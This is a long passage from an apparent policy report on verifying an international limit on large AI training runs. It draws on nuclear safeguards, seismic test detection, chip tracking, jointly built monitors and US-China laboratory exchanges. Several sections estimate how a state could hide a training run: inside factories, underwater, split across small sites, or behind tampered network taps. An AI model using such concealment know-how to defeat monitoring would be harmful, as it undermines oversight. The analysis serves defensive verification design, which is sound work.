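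Baker finds that safeguards focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although each state involved either gave up its weapons program or had it exposed before it made a bomb. Iraq came close enough to a bomb that alarmed governments strengthened the system. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then report activities such as uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice.

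Inspectors still have to know where to go. They rely on their own analysis and on tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give them. Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol is in force. That is encouraging, but the record would not include a program that nobody has found, and a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign the protocol.

Under an AI version of the protocol, governments would declare AI chip purchases, buildings with large power connections and contracts to rent computing abroad, in addition to training runs. Inspectors could compare these declarations with other evidence and visit sites where the two didn't match.

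### How a swipe sample reveals past enrichment

The IAEA also began taking environmental samples. An inspector wipes a surface, such as a pipe or a window ledge, with a cotton cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory searches the cloth for specks of uranium and measures the proportions of isotopes in individual specks. Uranium specks escape from enrichment equipment even when operators are careful.

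A speck containing uranium and measuring one thousandth of a millimeter across is enough to distinguish natural uranium from weapons-grade material. It weighs about five trillionths of a gram and contains roughly 10 billion uranium atoms, of which about 80 million are uranium-235 if the uranium is natural. An instrument that counted only one atom in a thousand would still register about 80,000 atoms of uranium-235 from a natural speck and about 10 million from a weapons-grade one.

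Measuring specks one at a time can reveal enriched uranium that an average would hide. If a cloth held 1,000 specks of natural uranium and one enriched to 90%, the average would be 0.8% uranium-235, barely above the natural 0.7%. Measured alone, the enriched speck would show that someone had produced or handled highly enriched uranium.

This evidence lasts, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. Cleaning often fails to remove it. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found enriched uranium particles. Iran said the highly enriched particles came from abroad on second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that this explained much of the contamination. A swipe can therefore show that enriched uranium was present without showing who enriched it.

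Several US laboratories have the skills this work needs. The National Academies study credits Oak Ridge with expertise in ultra-trace chemistry and in modeling how weather carries material through the air. Such modeling helps analysts trace particles collected outdoors back to a source.

### Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

Governments also monitor each other without asking permission, using satellites, seismometers and other tools that arms control treaties call national technical means. Verification of some US-Soviet arms agreements relied almost entirely on these tools. In 1963, after a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, the United States began launching Vela satellites with sensors from Los Alamos and Sandia. The satellites were designed to detect radiation from explosions in space, and later models also monitored the Earth for flashes.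 A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and few natural events look the same.

In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. Nobody has confirmed its source, and specialists still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test.

Underground tests produce no visible flash, so monitors look for the seismic waves they create. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces mostly compression waves. An earthquake also produces relatively strong shear waves, because rock slips along a fault. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes, and Livermore's models of ground shaking have made this analysis more sensitive. Sandia told the National Academies committee in 2020 that it was modernizing the National Data Center with the Air Force.

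The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) puts the smallest explosion the network can detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, or roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion. The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared.

A much smaller event led the US government to accuse China in 2026 of secretly testing a weapon at Lop Nur, its main test site, on June 22, 2020. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. A State Department official saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando, of the Norwegian monitoring organization NORSAR, agreed that the ratio of waves was consistent with an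 explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, and he thought the cause could have been natural. China denied the accusation. In a second statement, Floyd (2026) reported two tiny events 12 seconds apart.

A standard formula for explosions in hard rock shows how small the event was:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

Y is the yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT. An explosion of 500 tonnes gives a magnitude of about 4.2, and a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. The 5-tonne estimate is rough because the formula comes from much larger tests. However, a tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity (decoupling). In a 1966 US experiment in a salt cavity, this weakened the signal about seventyfold. If a tester at Lop Nur had muffled an explosion equally well, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes.

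Such doubts troubled the test-ban talks for decades, and the laboratories are still trying to reduce them. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that NNSA set off chemical explosives underground on September 30, 2026, to improve the detection of low-yield tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Because the experimenters know exactly what they set off, they can check how much of it their instruments detect.

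### How large a hidden data center would be

A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 of the slower chips used in the earlier examples, which perform about as well as Nvidia's H100. An H100 draws about 0.7 kW. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double this to 1.4 kW per chip, so the site would draw about 45 MW.

Two other sources support the estimate. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW with server and network overhead, which scales to 48 MW for 32,000 H100s. *Google Omaha*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that a data center in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of computing equipment, which scales to 38 MW before cooling.

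A load of 45 MW is about what 45,000 American homes use, but it is small for an AI data center. The Omaha site has more than five times as much power for its computers alone. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's largest site, to reach the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, about 44 times what the hidden run needs.

A 45 MW facility would not stand out among industrial sites either. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A large aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts. In China, 45 MW would be about 0.004% of national generation, so nobody could find the site from the country's total power use.

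Cooling is the clearest sign from above. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, and the equipment that removes it has to stand outdoors. *How to Catch a GPU* describes how this sign fades as sites shrink, rounding the power to 1 kW per chip:

| H100-class chips | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd, because the building needs only about 2,000 m² |
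| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like a 12-meter shipping container |

Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A small building with a row of towers is therefore worth investigating. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

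An undeclared 45 MW site is well above that threshold if its owner makes no effort to disguise it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if owners deliberately conceal their sites, nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. An owner could build inside an existing factory or beside a smelter, where another 45 MW of power and heat would look like part of the plant.

Hiding a facility underwater is probably a worse option. Teague and colleagues found that satellites would be unlikely to detect a submerged site's heat except in shallow, calm water, but that building the site would attract attention. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world may be suitable for laying the power cables. Maintenance is the larger obstacle. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. At the same rate per chip, a run on 32,000 chips would stop about 15 times a day.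 Some faults need a technician to unplug or clean a part, which is hard to do on the seabed.

The 45 MW figure will fall as chips improve. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and 395 MW for its computers. At that ratio of power to computing, the hidden run would need about 14 MW, not counting cooling. Spreading the run over a year would reduce that to about 3.5 MW, far below the size that the software could detect.

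### What remains after the run

Inspectors can find uranium particles decades after they were left behind, but a data center's heat dissipates within hours of the chips stopping, and its power draw ends at once. Monitors must therefore detect the heat and power use while the chips are running.

Suppose a thermal imaging satellite passes over a suspect building once a week, and clouds spoil half of its pictures. During a 90-day run it makes 12 passes, and the probability that clouds spoil every picture is about 0.02%. A cheater with 100,000 chips at 40% utilization could finish in 29 days, which allows only four passes and raises that probability to 6%. But a larger site is also easier to notice.

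These odds apply only if the satellite is already looking at the right building, and they concern only whether the building is busy. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says the images show which cooling systems and substations are under load. Its example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, and a hidden AI site might claim to be a bitcoin mine.

The building, its grid connection and the chips remain as evidence for longer, although nothing in the chips shows what they computed. The power company also has a record of roughly 97 million kilowatt-hours used in 90 days. In China, however, the state owns the main grid companies, so a foreign inspector could not treat such a record as independent.

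Workers could also reveal an undeclared site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025 at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which the builder plans to expand to 1.2 GW. If labor scaled with power, a 45 MW site would need only about 110 construction workers, and then technicians to keep the run going. A government could vet that many people, but they would still find it hard to keep such a large secret. How many would dare to report it depends on the country.

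### Split runs and closed sites

The cheater could split the run across several sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each would draw about 7 MW per site, just under the size at which the software began to miss data centers. With 1,000 chips per site, the cheater would need 32 sites of 1.4 MW each. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers with enough power for at least 1,000 chips, so monitors would have many legitimate data centers to rule out.

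More sites also give monitors more chances to find one. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of finding each site, they have a 52% chance of finding at least one of seven sites and a 97% chance of finding at least one of 32. But smaller buildings may be harder to find, and if the chance falls to 1% per site, the chance of finding at least one of the 32 is 28%. Finding one site could lead monitors to the rest, since the sites would have to exchange data and would probably share suppliers. However, *How to Catch a GPU* points out that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so informants may be less help. Tracking each chip from the factory would still work if the chips were spread among small sites.

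Military and intelligence sites are a different problem, because monitors may know where they are and still have no right to enter. Nuclear agreements are a weak precedent for gaining that access. The Additional Protocol matters most in states that have promised not to make nuclear weapons. The United States accepted an Additional Protocol but kept the right to exclude places for national security reasons. Under other treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases and let inspectors in, but the inspectors counted missiles and did not examine what the bases were working on.

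An agreement could let each government keep a fixed number of chips at sites closed to inspectors. At 40% utilization, about 7,900 H100-class chips would need a full year to reach 10^26 operations, so a government with a smaller quota could not complete a forbidden run in that time. Monitors would only have to count the chips that entered and left the closed sites. But both militaries would probably want far more than 7,900 chips, and a higher quota would make a secret run possible.

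### Following the chips

Every way of hiding a run requires chips. Scaling from the Omaha site's estimated cost of $9 billion, a data center with 32,000 chips would cost about $1.4 billion, which is a large purchase to hide. Splitting the run among 32 buildings doesn't reduce that cost. This strengthens the case for tracking chips, the approach Scher and Thiergart prefer.

Public research by Epoch AI has already linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

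Many unrecorded chips probably belong to small cloud companies that nobody has catalogued, so they were not necessarily smuggled. But a million chips would be enough for about 31 hidden runs at once. The same research had located the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, so knowing who owns a chip is little help in finding it. The hidden run would need less than 50 MW, and in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

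New chips are easier to control. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. But China makes its own AI chips, and tracking those would require access to Chinese factories. A stock hidden before the agreement would also become more useful as developers learned to train with less compute.

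Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a signed license, so a hidden site outside the system would soon be of little use. This requires chips that a government cannot tamper with, which do not yet exist. It would also let whoever issued the licenses switch off a rival's computers.

### Who should search

There is a good case for using the laboratories, which have spent decades inferring hidden activity from faint signals. They also operate some of the country's largest computers, so they could record what a known workload looks like from outside. The tunnel explosion suggests another experiment. A laboratory could install a few thousand chips in a building made to resemble a factory, then ask other teams to find it among ordinary sites. The results would show how well concealment works, a question on which published research mostly relies on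 guesses.

IFP wants intelligence agencies to use satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and chip trade records to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and how they use it. It compares this with the way US intelligence tracks nuclear material to support IAEA investigations. IFP also thinks governments may strike a deal before better verification technology is ready, and would then depend heavily on intelligence.

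IFP is probably right about who should run the search. Small data centers are hard to find mainly because they look like other buildings and use ordinary chillers, so sharper images would not distinguish them. Sales records and informants are more likely to reveal a site, and the laboratories have no special advantage in collecting either. Companies already sell thermal images, which weakens the argument for new sensors. The laboratories would be more useful for testing how well each method works and for judging doubtful signals, much as they do for nuclear tests. Elsewhere in its plan, IFP leaves room for this kind of research and cites Project Vela, the Pentagon research program behind the satellites, as a model.

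It is hard to persuade others with secret intelligence. After the 2026 accusation against China, outside experts could examine the seismic record because an international network had collected it, and they were not convinced. An agency that learned of a hidden data center from an informant might have no evidence it could safely show. It could give inspectors an address, as agencies do for the IAEA, but the inspectors could go there only if the agreement allowed visits to undeclared sites.

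## Building tools that both sides trust

Even inside a building, inspectors rely on instruments, and each side has reason to doubt an instrument that the other supplied. Arms control specialists treat this as two problems. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that a device's results are accurate, while certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe to use and reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer. A device needs both, and steps that help with one often make the other harder.

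### Authentication and certification

As with information barriers, each side would rather build the device itself. If the inspecting country supplies it, the host may want to replace some parts, and the inspectors could no longer trust it. If the host supplies it, the inspectors will want to test it.

Testing a device may not reveal that it has been rigged. Inspectors can check a detector against a source of known strength, but a dishonest builder could include a switch that responds only to a secret signal. If the signal is a string of 64 ones and zeros, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

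The two requirements also conflict over data. Inspectors want a monitor to sign its reports with a secret key, so that the host can't forge them. The host wants to read every report before it leaves the site, which rules out encryption. Designers can satisfy both sides by leaving the report readable and adding a signature. However, many signature methods use a random number, and the monitor's builder could choose that number to carry a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, identified this kind of channel in the late 1970s while studying a scheme for counting missiles in silos. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000. Some signature methods use no random number, but the host would have to check that the device used one of them.

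Daley extends the host's requirement to the whole monitoring system, arguing that the inspected country should be able to check what each channel collected and what the inspectors kept and disclosed. He adds that nobody yet knows whether monitoring of AI computing could meet this standard against a determined state.

### Testing instruments together

The longest joint effort to build trusted tools was for detecting nuclear tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from Western, Soviet-bloc and neutral countries worked out how to exchange and analyze seismic data. They ran three large trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the 1996 test-ban treaty adopted much of what they developed. A shared network makes authentication easier, because a falsified recording from one country would conflict with recordings from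 its neighbors.

Daley cites the group as evidence that technical testing can come before political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because the work took two decades and drew on existing arms control institutions. An AI counterpart would need to work in short cycles that participants could revise, and might begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Government agencies, chipmakers, cloud companies and independent scientists would test what each device can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

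The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a narrower dispute, over how to measure the size of Soviet nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (150,000 tonnes of TNT), but the United States doubted that distant seismometers were accurate enough. Rock in some regions carries seismic waves better than rock in others, so explosions of the same size can produce different magnitudes. By the earlier formula for hard rock, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by a factor of 1.85. A lawful test of 113 kilotons could therefore look like one of about 209 kilotons.

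The United States proposed measuring the shock wave close to the explosion instead. As *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains, the initial speed of the shock wave rises with the yield. The best American technique was CORRTEX, developed at Los Alamos. Technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the nuclear device. As the shock wave crushed the cable, instruments timed electrical pulses along it to measure its remaining length. The method is more intrusive than seismology, and the cable could also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the device's design.

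In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on September 14 an American team that included Los Alamos staff measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (Sykes and Ekstrom, 1989) estimated the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic records alone. The treaty came into force in December 1990, with new rules that allowed on-site measurement.

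Each government had let the other's weapons scientists work close to a live nuclear device, and both sides could measure the same explosion with their own instruments. Similarly, each country could run an agreed AI training job on harmless data while the other measured it with its own power sensors and network taps. Both would know the true size of the job, so they could see how large each instrument's error was.

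### Equipment for Russian weapons sites

After the Soviet Union collapsed, weapons scientists from Los Alamos and from Sarov, where Soviet scientists had developed their first atomic bomb, began joint work in basic science. The relationships they formed led to a larger program on controlling nuclear material. By May 1998, six US laboratories and the weapons institute at Snezhinsk had demonstrated a protection and accounting system at a research reactor there. They built it by adding American and Russian equipment to the Russians' existing computer system. The partners also found ways to confirm, without Americans entering the buildings, that Russian staff had done the agreed work.

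*Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes a project that went further. Under a 1994 agreement on warhead safety and security, a Moscow institute used only Russian technology to build an automated system for monitoring warheads in storage and transit. The institute also built a facility to test the system, and Sandia's experts and the Russians evaluated the design and test results together. Russia had little to fear from a device that its own engineers had made, so the remaining task was to convince the Americans that its readings were accurate. The project ended just before a full test planned for December 2008, which would have been the best evidence of that accuracy.

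Involving the IAEA added another difficulty because its inspectors come from many countries and must not learn how to make a warhead. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not used in new ones. They developed measuring equipment with information barriers and drafted a model agreement, but neither government put any weapons material under it.

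The United Kingdom and Norway began related work in 2007 to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify a dismantlement. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed host and British staff playing the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The exercise was a safe way to find faults in procedures, but it could show little about how rivals would behave, because the participants were allies and no real warhead secrets were involved. The two countries also designed an information barrier together.

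### The US-China laboratory exchange

The United States has tried this kind of work with China too. In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to start scientific contacts with China in support of arms control. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998) gives the Sandia project manager's account of the program. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Officials on both sides supervised the program but stayed out of the meetings. Unlike in its program with Russia, the United States sent no money to China, and each country contributed people and equipment.

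The main project was a joint demonstration of how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. The partners scheduled it for July 1998 in a vault-like room at a laboratory of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, just outside Beijing. China provided the room, real nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States provided security sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and software for measurement and accounting. This division kept American detectors away from the Chinese material, although the Chinese still had to trust or check the American software. To prepare, scientists from each side worked on the specifications in the other's laboratories and drew up a shared glossary.

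Projects that came closer to weapons secrets made less progress. In 1996 the Americans proposed that the two countries jointly analyze seismic waves from mining, which would help analysts tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. The Academy replied that this was outside its field. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted and analyzed China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might help others work out the yields of past tests.

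The institute had good reason to worry. Mine blasts of known size would show how well Chinese rock carries seismic waves, and American analysts had needed the same information about Soviet rock to correct their estimates of Soviet yields. The United States was also using its contacts with China to learn about Chinese tests. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), American scientists and intelligence staff visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities and learned the depth and geology of its test tunnels. That information later allowed the United States to estimate Chinese yields more precisely. In return, the Americans shared what they knew about verification and accounting for nuclear material.

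The two sides did find subjects that suited both. In August 1997 Sandia and Los Alamos gave a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help control nuclear exports, and 18 Academy scientists travelled 28 hours to attend. The US embassy called the event the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work. By 1998 the partners were discussing joint rehearsals of test-ban inspections. *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises* (Filarowski, 1998), a paper for a seminar in Shanghai that autumn, is about these rehearsals.

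On May 25, 1999, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The Cox Report also criticized the exchange, alleging that Chinese visitors came to the laboratories to collect intelligence and that their presence made it easier for China to target American weapons scientists. Di Capua (1999), writing from Livermore, replied in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* that everyone involved had recognized this risk at the start and acted to control it. He complained that the committee ignored those controls.

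*China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting* (Busch, 2002) reports that all contact under the program stopped, even though inquiries cleared it of involvement in the espionage scandal. The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling nuclear information (Congressional Research Service, 2000). By then Congress had created the NNSA in response to the affair.

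Civilian cooperation recovered better than the exchange between weapons laboratories. Pregenzer reports a second joint demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and a January 2011 agreement to build a nuclear security center there, with test facilities based largely on Sandia's. But in 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratory exchange to resume, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

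An AI exchange could face similar accusations. The Asia Society analysis notes that American concerns about cyber theft and about Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of American ones already make some subjects hard to discuss. The 1990s program had careful controls and a modest agenda, but a scandal elsewhere still ended it within weeks. A new exchange would need a defined process for investigating accusations, so that one allegation did not stop all the work.

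### Chips that one side designed

American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. If an agreement relied on features built into those chips, China would be at a disadvantage both as host and as inspector.

| Chips and location | What the host might fear | What the inspector might fear |
|---|---|---|
| American chips in China | Hidden features that leak data or shut the chips down | That the owner extracts the signing key |
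| American chips in the United States | Little, because the designer is a domestic company | That the designer helps the owner to sign false records |
| Chinese chips in China | Little, for the same reason | That the designer helps the owner to sign false records |

Chinese officials have already raised the possibility of hidden features. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Researchers have also proposed location checks to verify an agreement, so Beijing may see such checks as a way to enforce American export controls.

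Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines the US government taking direct control of the most advanced AI development. She recommends that such a project have a team to develop verification technology, including controls inside chips, and to seek international cooperation on standards. That cooperation would be essential because China would have little reason to accept a monitoring device from a project competing with it unless Chinese engineers could examine the device themselves.

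### Sharing control of the device

Engineers could look for hidden features in a chip if its maker published the circuit plans and software. They would also need to confirm that the finished chip matched the plans by removing its layers one at a time and photographing them. This isn't practical for a leading AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors, far too small to see with an optical microscope, and the company has strong commercial reasons to keep the design secret.

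A separate monitor could be much simpler. A device that records power use might need a chip with perhaps a million transistors, made with older technology whose features are large enough to see under an optical microscope. Factories in both countries could make such a chip. Power sensors and network taps attach to the outside of the equipment, so the parties would not have to trust the AI chip. But power readings are ambiguous, so they would be weaker evidence than a reliable log inside the chip.

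The two countries could also make the monitors together, with engineers from each side present at every step. It is hard to imagine them making leading AI chips together while the United States is tightening China's access to those chips. A simple monitor would reveal much less, although the United States might have to exempt it from export rules.

Someone could still tamper with individual devices after manufacture. One defense is to make more monitors than the agreement needs and let the other side choose at random which ones to install and which to take apart. How well this works depends on what the cheater is trying to do. The example site has 1,400 racks with one network tap on each. If the host makes the taps and wants to hide a training run on 32,000 chips, it must falsify the taps on about 444 racks, or 32% of the total. Inspectors who took apart ten taps at random would have a 98%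 chance of opening at least one falsified tap. If they recognized the tampering only half the time, they would still have about an 82% chance of detecting it.

If the inspecting country makes the taps and wants to steal information, one altered tap might be enough. A host that took apart ten of the 1,400 taps would have a 0.7% chance of finding it, and would have to take apart 1,330 for a 95% chance. Random selection is therefore much better at exposing false reports than at exposing a leak. This favors letting the host build the monitors and the inspectors sample them, which is close to what Sandia and the Moscow institute tried.

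Sampling would not reveal a flaw that the builder had disguised and put into every copy. Experts would have to find it by studying the design and attacking it. Daley expects that some of these tests would be too sensitive to publish. He suggests that a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, could keep the methods secret while publishing its conclusions and their uncertainty. Those conclusions would reassure the parties only if they trusted the panel's members and how it kept their secrets.

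### What Sandia's staff and Chinese experts propose

In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Sandia staff members Camp and Bachman count at least eight unofficial or semi-official US-China dialogues on AI since 2022, and find that most participants came from foreign policy or the military. They want more engineers and company staff to take part, with the national laboratories as hosts. Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center has worked on monitoring and confidence-building since 1994. Camp and Bachman cite its work with Russian scientists and say the center could act as a neutral third party.

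Beijing might not accept that description, because the center belongs to a laboratory that helps design American nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman propose dialogue rather than verification tools. They would focus official talks on military uses of AI, because the Trump administration does not want to burden American companies. Those talks would not cover the commercial data centers where developers train the largest models. If cooperation with China proves impossible, Camp and Bachman suggest working with the United Kingdom and Japan. Allies could rehearse inspections, as Britain and Norway did, but China would still have to test the equipment for itself.

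Beijing's published positions leave room for discussion but barely address inspection. According to Camp and Bachman, a 2022 position paper asks developers to make AI verifiable and traceable. A 2023 initiative supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and a 2024 declaration names the UN as the main channel. All three documents also call for respect for national differences. A government can ask its own developers to make AI verifiable without agreeing to foreign inspection. After the 2024 Geneva talks, China also criticized American "restrictions and pressures," so it might well ask for looser chip controls in return for access.

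In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks openness about strategic capabilities will be hard in the near term because of verification problems and a lack of trust. On military matters, he advises building on principles that both sides already accept before attempting technical cooperation. He sees more room for civilian work on shared risks, such as loss of control over advanced systems and terrorists' use of AI.

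The 1990s exchange followed a similar order: it began with protecting nuclear material and left weapons aside. For AI, the Asia Society analysis suggests that the most manageable early subject may be preventing third parties from using models to develop nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. That would be hard to discuss without the Department of Energy and the NNSA. A test of power sensors on an ordinary commercial server might also be acceptable, since it need not involve either government's secrets.

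Finding the right Chinese partner would be harder than it was in the 1990s. At the end of the 1997 export workshop, an Academy representative said that its scientists were China's nuclear weapons experts and "the government has to listen to us." No Chinese body yet has comparable standing on AI. The Asia Society analysis finds a similar weakness in Washington, where the officials who know most about evaluating advanced models have little power to act on the results.

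## How much doubt an agreement can bear, and how fast cheating must be found

Even an instrument that both governments trust will miss some cheating and raise some false alarms. Verification is adequate when officials judge that they can tolerate the cheating it would miss. Measurements constrain this judgment, because nobody can credibly promise to catch what the sensors can't detect, but two governments with the same data may still reach different conclusions.

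### What counts as adequate

The closest thing to an official American test of effective verification dates from the 1980s. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, INF Treaty negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, Secretary of State during the START talks, added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger.

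The test contains no numbers because the answer depends on the weapon and the treaty. Twenty extra warheads would hardly matter between two countries that each have thousands, but they would matter a lot in a country that has promised to have none. In the reference case, a secret run of 10^26 operations would be alarming if nobody had trained anything larger. If the other side was openly doing runs of 10^27, the same run might be a breach that both could tolerate.

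An AI agreement would still need numerical standards for detection. Daley asks what size of undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and expects governments to fight over each answer.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some doubtful tremors. Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

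According to the former diplomat James Goodby, Soviet experts had agreed to a monitoring system after technical talks that Eisenhower proposed in 1958, and negotiators came close to a treaty in 1960. The proposed number of inspections then changed for reasons that had little to do with seismology. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* reports that the Soviet Union offered three in August 1960, against an American figure of 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961.

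In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four on-site inspections a year. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department publication, that figure came from informal conversations held without an interpreter, in which the American negotiator Arthur Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven.

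Technical evidence can show how much the four extra visits would improve the chance of finding a secret test. Suppose that seismometers recorded 100 doubtful tremors a year, that ten of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test. Three visits would have a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. If only one tremor was a test, the chances would be 3% and 7%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But calculation cannot determine whether a 27% or 53% chance of exposure is enough to deter a government.

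The dispute over muffled explosions was similar. In 1963 nobody had yet measured how well a large cavity could hide a nuclear explosion. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American position that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons. If that figure applied to unmuffled explosions, and a cavity weakened the signal seventyfold, as in the 1966 salt-cavity experiment, then a 350-kiloton explosion in a cavity, more than 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, could also go unnoticed.

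Opponents could treat this possibility as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters could reply that the cavity would have to be about 70 times as large as one that muffled five kilotons, and that the tester would have to dig it and dispose of the rock unnoticed. Both arguments rested on real physics but made different assumptions about geology and construction.

In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would allow no inspections at all. Instead of compromising at five, the negotiators settled for a treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and both governments went on testing underground.

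### Why access that reassures one side exposes the other

Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this fear is the main reason governments so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement must reveal enough for each side to know that the other is complying, but not so much that either side could use the information to attack or outbuild the other.

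They express the first requirement as a condition on the state that might cheat. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, it will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

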